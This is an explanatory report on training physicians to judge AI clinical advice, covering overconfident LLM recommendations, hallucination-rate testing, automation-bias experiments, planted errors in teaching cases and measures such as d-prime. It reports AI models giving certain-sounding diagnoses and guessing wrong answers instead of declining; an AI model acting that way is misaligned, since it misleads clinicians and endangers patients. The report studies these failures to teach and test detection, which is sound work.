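Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with these findings have a dissection. An AI that calls the diagnosis certain in all 100 is overconfident every time, including the 70 times the diagnosis is right. The scan later shows whether the diagnosis was right, but the AI's certainty has to be judged on the evidence available before the scan.

| | Scan shows a dissection | Scan shows no dissection |
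|---|---|---|
| **"This is certainly a dissection"** | Right but overconfident | Wrong and overconfident |
| **"This is probably a dissection, so scan now"** | Right and suitably cautious | Wrong but suitably cautious |

Before the scan, the best decision is the same in all four situations. A teacher can therefore use the overconfident version with two endings. In one, the scan confirms a dissection. In the other, the aorta is normal, the man has had a small heart attack, and an old narrowing in the artery to his left arm explains the unequal pressures. A learner who accepted the AI's certainty makes the same mistake in both endings, even though the diagnosis is right in the first.

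If every overconfident example in a course were wrong, learners could learn to reject any advice that sounds confident. This would serve them badly with LLMs, which typically give clear, definitive recommendations without showing their internal uncertainty, according to *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*. LLMs may also state a diagnosis without mentioning the alternatives. Their tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

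Models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know something. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 open-ended factual questions and scores its accuracy separately from its "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, gives a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though not all the models ran at the same effort setting.

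These rates measure how often a model guesses wrong on the questions it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers, a fifth of all the answers it offers. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives about one wrong answer, less than 2% of those it offers.

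The test measures factual recall, so it cannot show how often a model is overconfident about a patient. But it suggests that examples from one product may prepare physicians poorly for another. The rise from 51% to 59% between two OpenAI models shows that a newer version does not always guess less. Teachers should therefore collect examples from the tool their learners use and recheck them after each update.

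### What people learned from failures in training

Training can warn physicians that AI makes mistakes or let them experience the mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people learn more from the experience. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it sounded an alarm, then displayed a diagnosis and a recommended repair.

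Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They had to do this while also doing two smaller tasks. Everyone received a warning that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid handled all ten training faults correctly for one group but stayed silent during two of the ten for the other. After each 20-minute training unit, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults.

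The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid worked properly for the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings checked per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing** | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| **Overlooked the first fault the aid missed** | 18% | 80% |
| **Overlooked the second fault the aid missed** | 18% | 22% |
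| **Followed the false diagnosis** | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warned group nearly caught up after the aid failed once. This suggests that the warning had little effect and that experiencing a failure caused the improvement. In a hospital, it is better for physicians to experience that first failure with an invented patient than with a real one.

But the missed alarms did not protect students against the false diagnosis. Both groups had checked about 60% of the readings needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses. Students who later caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of them, while those who followed it had checked only 49%.

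In a companion experiment from 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper used false diagnoses in training instead. Bahner and colleagues report that participants who saw these false diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had received only a warning. In an exploratory analysis, they did not check more when the aid gave no diagnosis.

A larger experiment tested whether seeing one false diagnosis helps people catch another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task and the same kind of warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was false. The aid then worked correctly on 5 or 20 faults before giving another false diagnosis. Of these 44 students, 2 (4.5%) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20%) who had not seen a false one before. Whether the aid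 had been right 5 or 20 times made no clear difference.

Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly even after it recovered, looking at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. Physicians may therefore be able to keep checking an AI tool after they regain trust in it, although this experiment covered only a few hours.

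Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. "What were the arm pressures?" is therefore a better question for a teacher to ask than "Did you check the arm pressures?", because a learner who took in nothing may honestly answer yes to the second.

### Teaching each kind of failure

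The Berlin results suggest that learning about one kind of failure doesn't make people more careful in general. Missed alarms made students more alert when the aid was silent, and false diagnoses made them more careful about diagnoses. In medicine, the closest equivalents are incomplete and incorrect advice. A course with only wrong diagnoses might therefore leave physicians just as likely to overlook something the AI fails to mention. That would be a serious gap, since missed cancers did much more damage than false marks in Taib and colleagues' mammography study.

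Bahner and colleagues regard this narrow effect as mostly good, because the students kept trusting the parts of the aid that had worked. A physician should likewise be able to distrust an LLM's drug doses without ignoring its lists of possible diagnoses.

The evidence comes from settings very different from medical practice. The 18% in the missed-alarm experiment was two of eleven people. With so few participants and only one false diagnosis, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit for commission errors. The students were not experts, could check whether the aid was right with a few clicks, and took the test on the same day as the training. An LLM also combines its warnings, diagnoses and recommendations in one piece of text, so a physician might generalize more readily from one kind of failure to another. These experiments are a good reason to include both incorrect and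 incomplete examples, which takes little effort. They do not show that physicians trained this way will make fewer mistakes, and they did not test overconfident advice.

They also seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Manzey also worked on all three Berlin experiments. Much of the conflict disappears if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the review is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect. Some students still overlooked missed alarms after encountering them in training, and a few followed a second false diagnosis. Warnings alone gave weak protection, which is consistent with the review's conclusion about instructions. Experience of a particular failure can probably make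 a similar error less common without eliminating it.

### Choosing examples that show where a tool fails

The Berlin students learned that their aid could fail, but not when. Conditional reliance requires physicians to know which cases a tool handles badly. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing examples that teach this.

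The method starts with cases whose answers are known. For each case, a program compares the AI's expected error with the human's and marks the one with the lower error as the better choice. The program uses a model of learning in which people apply the lesson from an example to similar cases and follow their old habits elsewhere. It then builds the teaching set by repeatedly adding the example, along with the surrounding region of similar cases, that would prevent the most further errors.

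The researchers proved that choosing examples one by one, as the program does, achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size, provided that people generalize from examples as the method assumes. If L₀ is the expected number of errors without teaching and L* is the expected number after the best set, the program's set leaves at most L* + (L₀ − L*)/e errors, where e is about 2.718. For example, if the best set would reduce 100 errors to 40, the program's set would leave no more than about 62.

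For each example, the learner answers a question, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI was the better choice. The learner then sees two related examples for which the best choice differs, with a short description of the region of similar cases, and writes a rule for when to rely on the AI. Suppose a tool reads standard chest X-rays well but often misreads portable ones taken at the bedside. A resident might interpret a portable image that the tool gets wrong, compare it with a similar standard image that the tool gets right, and write the rule "Don't rely on it for portable X-rays."

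The researchers tested the method on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers learned from nine examples chosen by the new method, and 50 learned through LIME, a technique that highlights the words that most influence a model. The last 50 had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The trained workers could not see its answer during the test, so they had to decide from what they had learned.

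Of the 50 workers taught by the new method, 25 correctly described where the AI failed, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at questions about musicians.

| Group | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **New method, all workers** | 58.2 |
| **New method, correct rules** | 62.8 |
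| **New method, incorrect rules** | 53.5 |
| **LIME** | 52.9 |
| **No training, AI answer visible** | 57.6 |

The training produced no clear average gain over the untrained group, although that group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Workers who wrote correct rules scored about nine points higher than those who did not. The rules may have helped them, or they may have been more careful or capable to begin with. Even these workers often failed to follow their rules. Medical teachers should therefore read the rules that learners write, correct them and give the learners practice in applying them.

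Real AI tools seldom fail in such clear patterns. The researchers used a simulated AI partly because the real one they analyzed had only a few small areas of error. The method also works much less well without information about where the learners make mistakes. In computer simulations with 30 examples, accuracy fell 6 points short of the ideal when the program had this information about the simulated learners, 13 points short when it didn't, and 17 points short without any teaching. A set of cases that suits cardiologists may therefore be a poor choice for family physicians.

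A hospital could start by choosing examples by hand, without an algorithm. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seven handpicked examples helped people recognize when an AI would fail at answering questions about pictures. In radiology, Hodder (2025), then a medical student, proposes teaching libraries of AI misreadings, such as surgical scar tissue that an AI marks as pneumonia. Such a library should also include similar images that the AI reads correctly. Otherwise, residents will learn that it makes mistakes but not when to expect them.

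### How many examples should be wrong

A good tool makes too few mistakes for physicians to get enough practice catching them. If it is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will contain no errors. Teachers therefore have to add errors. The aid in Bahner and colleagues' training missed 20% of faults. Bihorac reports that three of the six suggestions available to one group in the Lahore trial contained errors.

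Errors added to teaching cases can give learners a false idea of how often AI fails. Suppose a learner doubts 60% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice. If half the advice in a course is wrong, the learner will have 30 justified doubts and 10 unjustified ones in 100 cases, so rejecting all doubted advice will be correct 75% of the time. If the hospital's tool is wrong in only 10% of cases, the learner will have 6 justified doubts and 18 unjustified ones in 100 cases. Doubt is still a good reason to check the tool's advice, but rejecting it without checking would be wrong 75% of the time.

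Teachers should tell physicians that they have added errors and give the tool's actual accuracy, if known. But that figure alone may soon lose its effect. In an experiment that Mozannar and colleagues cite, a model's stated accuracy influenced people's trust at first, but much less once they had watched the model work. It would therefore make sense to end a course with a longer series of cases in which most of the advice is right, as it would be in the clinic.

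The best proportion of AI errors in a course also depends on how learners already treat AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found strong under-reliance among dermatologists. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 139 times out of 1,384, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times out of 569. A course full of AI errors would probably have made this group's under-reliance worse.

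Some groups might need more incorrect examples. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones. A short test before the course, with both correct and incorrect advice, would show which mistake the learners make more often.

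No experiment seems to have compared different proportions of these examples in medical training. For a mixed group, a sensible starting point might be 20 cases: ten with sound advice, three with incorrect advice, three with incomplete advice and four with overconfident advice. Three of the four overconfident cases would name the right diagnosis. The leading diagnosis would then be wrong in four of the 20 cases, and learners would have no reason to assume that every case contains a trap.

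The cases should appear in an unpredictable order. In the pilot study, participants who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next. The researchers do not treat this as proof that trust carries over, but shuffling the cases is an easy precaution. It also stops learners from guessing that an error is due after three correct answers in a row.

### Feedback without false lessons

Learners may not be able to tell from the patient's outcome alone whether the advice was right. Physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every outcome immediately and still believed in a meaningless AI label. After each case, the teacher should therefore give the correct answer, identify any flaw in the advice and explain whether the learner could have detected it.

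Heslin recommends simulations in which learners face AI advice that conflicts with their own judgment and receive immediate feedback. That feedback can still come after some discussion. Bihorac describes a trial with fourth-year medical students in China that compared an AI tutor that gave answers on request with one that only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to the tutors, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning tutor solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result comes from one case and from 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial, but it supports asking learners for their reasons before giving the answer.

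When the advice was wrong, instructors must give the correct answer afterward, or learners may remember the error as a fact, an example of what Abdulnour and colleagues call "mis-skilling". In Columbia University's study, beginners resisted wrong advice less well than experienced physicians, so they should start with errors about diseases they have already studied. In the chest pain case, the debriefing should end with the correct plan in writing, including why anticoagulation could be dangerous. Any copy of the advice that learners keep should be clearly labeled as flawed.

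The examples may also contain errors that the teacher did not intend. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, students used AI to create cases, and teachers corrected them during class presentations. The students said they might have absorbed false information without this correction. The article also cites a study that found invented or contradictory details in about one in six AI-generated clinical cases. A teacher who uses an LLM to write the four versions must therefore check the patient's history and test results as carefully as the advice.

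The answer key can be wrong too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) rechecked the correct answers in an experiment in which 51 people read medical images with AI. An independent radiologist's readings changed how the researchers classified responses to five of the 27 images. On three images, 101 responses that had looked like over-reliance turned out to be appropriate, and on the other two, 51 that had looked appropriate turned out to be over-reliance. A teacher using the original key would have penalized learners for some good decisions and rewarded them for some bad ones.

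A later scan or operation can confirm or rule out a suspected dissection. Many treatment decisions have no such test, so the teacher should ask several specialists to judge such a case independently before using it. If they disagree, the teacher can still use the case to discuss acceptable risk but should not mark either choice as wrong.

Learners can also correct some of the errors themselves. Harvard Medical School's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors* describes a course in which learners keep a table of AI claims. Beside each claim, they list the source, its type and whether it supports the claim. For the chest pain case, they could add a line for each fact about the patient and note where it appears in the record. The table would expose an invented arm pressure or guideline, but it would not reveal that dissection was missing from the list of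 diagnoses, because it includes only what the AI mentioned.

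## How to measure whether training worked

The kinds of prepared cases used to teach physicians to question AI advice can also test them, as long as the test cases are new. The test has to measure discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, because a course can improve physicians' knowledge, confidence, ratings of trust and sometimes the accuracy of their decisions without changing their discrimination.

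### What the usual measures miss

A knowledge test can show that a physician knows LLMs invent citations, but not whether the physician will open a citation at the end of a long shift or notice that the article is about a different kind of patient.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to behavior. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of triage for intensive care, physicians gave the computer models a median trust score of 4 out of 10, yet their ratings of the patients moved an average of 34% of the way toward the system's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

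Trust and behavior also didn't match in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the pilot study of mostly nurses. The 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short cases with a recommendation from an LLM, which was right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in eleven. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then used a seven-point scale to rate how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). After statistical adjustment, their average rating was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, so a course leader who saw only the ratings might conclude that the group could spot bad advice. The low ratings may have come mainly from those who rejected the advice, so the results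 don't show that people recognized errors and accepted them anyway.

A measure called "behavioral" may still measure opinion. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank three AI systems' answers to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt each one. The researchers called the result behavioral trust, but the physicians never had to make a decision using the answers.

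Learners' confidence is informative only when compared with whether their answers are correct. In Teng and colleagues' trial, for example, students were confident but misled. A course that raises confidence equally in right and wrong answers has not taught learners to judge advice.

Accuracy seems a safer measure and is the most common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, so even the better measures have rarely been used with professionals.

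Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why accuracy is not enough. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person follows seven of its ten answers. They may get 4, 6, 8 or 10 questions right, depending on which answers they follow. Accuracy can also rise even if the person cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who follows a random 70% of the answers will be right 58% of the time on average, and a course that merely persuaded them to follow every answer would raise that to 70%.

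An overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this kind of score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so the gain came from following right advice more often. The researchers warn against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

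### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, can separate discrimination from general suspicion. It assumes that all advice arouses some doubt, that wrong advice usually arouses more, and that a learner rejects advice when the doubt exceeds a threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is how much more doubt wrong advice arouses, on average, than right advice. The criterion, c, describes where the learner sets the threshold.

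d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A learner who rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 10% or nearly 100%. A positive c means the learner leans toward accepting advice, and a negative c means they lean toward rejecting it.

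The table starts from the pooled results of the nurse study and adds two imaginary courses. The first row's d′ and c come from the exact counts, not the rounded percentages.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50% | 16% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| **After course A** | 70% | 33% | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| **After course B** | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

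Courses A and B both raise the rejection of wrong advice from 50% to 70%, so a test with only wrong advice could not show the difference between them. But learners who took course A also reject right advice twice as often as before. They have only become more suspicious, and their d′, which measures how well they distinguish right advice from wrong, has hardly changed. Course B made its learners better at distinguishing the two.

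Accuracy, the share of advice that learners handle correctly, would be a confusing measure of course A because it depends on how much of the advice in the test is wrong. If half is wrong, accuracy rises from 66.8% to 68.5%, so the course seems to help slightly. If a tenth is wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 67%. Course B raises accuracy in both cases, to 80% and 88% respectively.

No single value of c is best, because the right threshold depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice does more harm. With a d′ of 0.98 and a tool that is right nine times in ten, learners who weighed both mistakes equally would be right most often if they rejected fewer than one recommendation in 100. That calculation applies to outright rejection, and a much weaker doubt can justify a quick check.

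Scoring choices also affect d′. Half of the participants in the nurse study had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of right ones, which raises d′ from 0.98 to 1.08. Reporting missing answers separately is better, since a physician who ran out of time has not necessarily rejected the recommendation.

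Individual scores are imprecise as well. If a learner with a true d′ of 0.98 judges ten right and ten wrong pieces of advice, the standard error of the measured d′ is about 0.6. Twenty cases per person can show that a group improved, but they are too few to show that one physician did. The formula also gives no finite score for a learner who rejects all the wrong advice, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total.

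*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) used signal detection to test 137 general practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals. The trainees judged ChatGPT-4o's answers to medical examination questions, and half of the answers were wrong. They worked in supervised groups to prevent them from looking things up, so the test measured whether they recognized errors unaided, not how well they could check answers. The median trainee accepted 86% of the right answers but also 74% of the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 55%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and average d′ was 0.39. The study counted acceptances instead of rejections, but this does not change d′.

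The trainees' accuracy was lowest on questions that required the most clinical judgment, yet their d′ was higher on those questions than on simple recall. This is probably because ChatGPT had answered most of the hardest questions wrong. People who accept nearly every answer score low wherever most answers are wrong, even if they are slightly better at spotting errors there.

### What a first answer adds

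A physician who accepts correct advice may have already known the answer. To find out whether the advice made a difference, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice and then let the physician revise that answer. They can also measure how much the answer changed.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

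Suppose a GP estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 4%, sees a calculator's estimate of 12%, and then settles on 8%. The GP has moved halfway to the calculator's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the GP ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) found that British GPs gave about equal weight to their own estimates of bowel cancer risk and to those of an established calculator. People had favored their own estimates in many earlier experiments, which mostly involved students and low-stakes tasks. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated the chance that patients with advanced cancer would soon die. They gave an average weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's advice and 0.31 to another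 clinician's.

The formula does not work if the first estimate already equals the advice. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, had to drop 2.3% of answers for this reason. The final estimate should also lie between the first estimate and the advice. More importantly, a high weight is good only if the advice is good. A training study should therefore calculate the weight separately for accurate and misleading advice and see whether the gap between the two weights grows.

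Many medical decisions are choices between named options, such as which disease a patient has. For these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, among those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, among those where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

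Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 200 lay people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half also saw highlighted words that explained the AI's advice. The table compares their results with figures calculated from two studies of dermatology physicians described earlier.

| Participants | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay people, advice only** | 30% | 72% |
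| **Lay people, advice with highlighted words** | 39% | 69% |
| **Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance*** | 10% | 86% |
| **Dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study** | 64% | 65% |

The highlighted words made lay people more willing to accept correct advice without clearly making them worse at resisting wrong advice. Their final accuracy was 56% with the highlighting and 54% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so measuring only accuracy might have missed the improvement. The two groups of physicians answered different questions with different tools, but the contrast suggests that they needed different training.

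These measures leave out every case in which the physician's first answer matches the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that older scoring methods count a shared mistake as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues do not count it at all. Leaving these cases out avoids blaming the AI for errors that physicians would have made anyway, which were common in the Spanish consultations. But it also means the measures can't show whether a course taught physicians to question advice they already agree with.

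Relative AI reliance is also hard to compare between trained and untrained physicians, because if a course improves their first answers, it changes which cases enter the calculation. Trained physicians may get the easier cases right on their own, so the AI could help them only on the hardest ones. Their relative AI reliance could then fall even though they had become better at using advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to their first answer, and that in much real work they don't have to give one before seeing the AI's advice. A good test would therefore ask for a first answer in some cases and show the advice immediately in others. Researchers can calculate d′ for both kinds of case.

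### A trial that would isolate the effect of training

Physicians could score higher on a test after the course than before it because they have practiced the test. A convincing trial would randomly assign physicians either to a course on questioning AI advice or to an equally long course on something else. Both groups would then take the same test, which would include both right and wrong AI advice.

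Each test case should have one version with correct AI advice and one with wrong advice, and each physician should see one of the two at random. In the nurse study, the wrong recommendations always came with the same cases at the same points in the sequence, so some of the difference in trust may have come from the cases themselves. A few cases should have no AI advice, to show whether the course simply made physicians better at diagnosis.

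The test should include kinds of error that the course did not teach. If physicians practised on invented test results, it should also include missing diagnoses or wrong doses. The Berlin experiments give reason to expect that learning will carry over poorly to other kinds of error, so results for familiar and unfamiliar errors should be reported separately.

Physicians who have just finished a course on AI errors will be looking for them. A second test some months later, presented as ordinary clinical cases with mostly correct advice, would better show what they do when nobody has just warned them about errors. Having fewer errors in the advice makes the estimate of d′ less precise, so this test needs more cases or more physicians.

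The people who score the written diagnoses and plans should not know which course each physician took, and specialists should agree on the correct answers before the trial begins. The main result would be the difference in d′ between the groups, reported with each group's rejection rates for right and wrong advice. With 50 physicians in each group and 20 cases per physician, half with right advice and half with wrong, chance variation in the answers alone would give that difference a standard error of about 0.13. The trial would clearly detect a gain as large as course B's but could easily miss a gain of 0.2. Differences between physicians would make the estimate even less precise.

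Even a delayed test can mislead if the physicians have not used AI since training, because their behavior changes as they use it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

One proposal is to separate several effects. Suppose that physicians without AI are right in 70% of cases throughout a trial, while those with AI are right in 80% on their first day with it and 74% after three months. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points and the "habituation effect" is a loss of 6, leaving an overall gain of 4. If the same physicians would be right in only 66% of cases once the hospital switched the AI off, the "skilling effect" would be a loss of 4 points compared with colleagues who had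 never used it.

To estimate all of these, Wang and Baiocchi would give some physicians AI throughout the trial and others none. Other groups would start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead switch the AI on or off at random for each case. That can bias the result, because advice on earlier patients may affect how a physician handles a later patient without AI.

Their design measures the effect of an AI tool, but the same reasoning applies to a course. Training might work well for a week, then lose its effect as months of mostly right advice make physicians complacent. Or it might prevent some of that complacency, in which case a test on the last day of the course would underestimate its value. Trained and untrained physicians should therefore use the same tool between the early and late tests. The design assumes that the tool stays the same, so an update during the trial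 would make the results harder to interpret.

### Decisions that are neither acceptance nor rejection

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers depend too heavily on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Physicians often use only part of a recommendation, and in a hospital the advice may arrive at a different time than it did in the experiment. The AI's task may also be only a small part of the physician's work. A wrong diagnosis from an AI might prompt a test that helps the patient, yet most experiments would record only that the AI misled the physician. AI can also help in ways that such experiments do not measure, such as by making it easier for a physician to explain a decision to a colleague.

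*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same team, supports the point about partial use. The clinicians who found an AI treatment adviser most useful treated it as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment.

A larger experiment shows that a simple score can miss a lot. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose from a grid of treatments combining different amounts of fluid with different doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but always following the AI would have led to an optimal choice in only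 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Many physicians who received poor advice chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one on the grid. These neighboring treatments were optimal much more often than choices further away. An accept-or-reject score would count such an adjustment as a rejection, as if the physician had ignored the AI. However, the recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose the exact treatment it named, and this effect was about as strong for poor advice as for good advice.

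Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic settings. In a training trial, d′ suits questions with a clear right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. For treatment plans, specialists can rate the possible choices in advance, as the sepsis experts did, and physicians can write their plans in their own words, including any tests they would order. A physician who responds to doubtful advice by ordering the right scan would then get credit, even without accepting or rejecting the AI's diagnosis.

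## What trials show about training and advice-taking

Apparently nobody has randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training and then given both groups wrong AI advice. The closest experiments with physicians are three randomized trials that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan. Every participant had already taken a course on LLMs, so the trials show how trained physicians handle AI advice but not what the course changed. Most studies of training itself have measured confidence, attitudes or test scores, and few have tested how learners respond to wrong advice.

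### Three trials with trained physicians

| Trial | Physicians | What the groups received | Diagnostic reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2024 to May 2025** | 60, of whom 58 finished | GPT-4o and ordinary references, or ordinary references alone | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without |
| **June to August 2025** | 44 | GPT-4o's advice without added errors, or with errors in three of six cases | 84.9% without errors, 73.3% with them |
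| **From January 2026** | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1's advice with errors in three of six cases, either with warnings or without | 7.6 points higher with warnings |

In the two 2025 trials, the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included practice in using LLMs and recognizing when they are wrong. Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the 2026 trial's registration, sets a minimum of ten hours, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. It does not mention practice with deliberately planted errors. In the Berlin experiments on automated aids, such practice protected people better than warnings did.

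In the earliest trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The group without GPT-4o could use any resource except an LLM, including the research database PubMed and Google without its AI summaries, according to Veeva's copy of the trial registration, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each vignette.

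Both Lahore groups had taken the course, so the 27.5-point gain measures what GPT-4o added for trained physicians. The course may have contributed a lot to that gain or nothing. Goh and colleagues had found a gain of only two points among US physicians, most of whom had little experience with LLMs, and Cusacovich and colleagues write that recent work suggests LLMs may help more when physicians also have AI-literacy training. But the difference between the two gains could also come from other differences between the trials. The Lahore physicians had a newer model, and they had far more room to improve because they scored 43% without it, while the US physicians scored 74% without theirs.

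Twenty hours of training apparently did not eliminate physicians' under-reliance on GPT-4o. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed. In many other cases, physicians probably left good advice unused, or never obtained it because of how they asked.

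### What happened when the advice was wrong

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for over-reliance. Researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had 75 minutes, could use ordinary references and could choose whether to consult the AI's advice. About 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

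*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as identifiable by trained doctors. One of them was the invented electromyogram in the myasthenia gravis case. The researchers randomized the order of the cases so that physicians could not detect a pattern.

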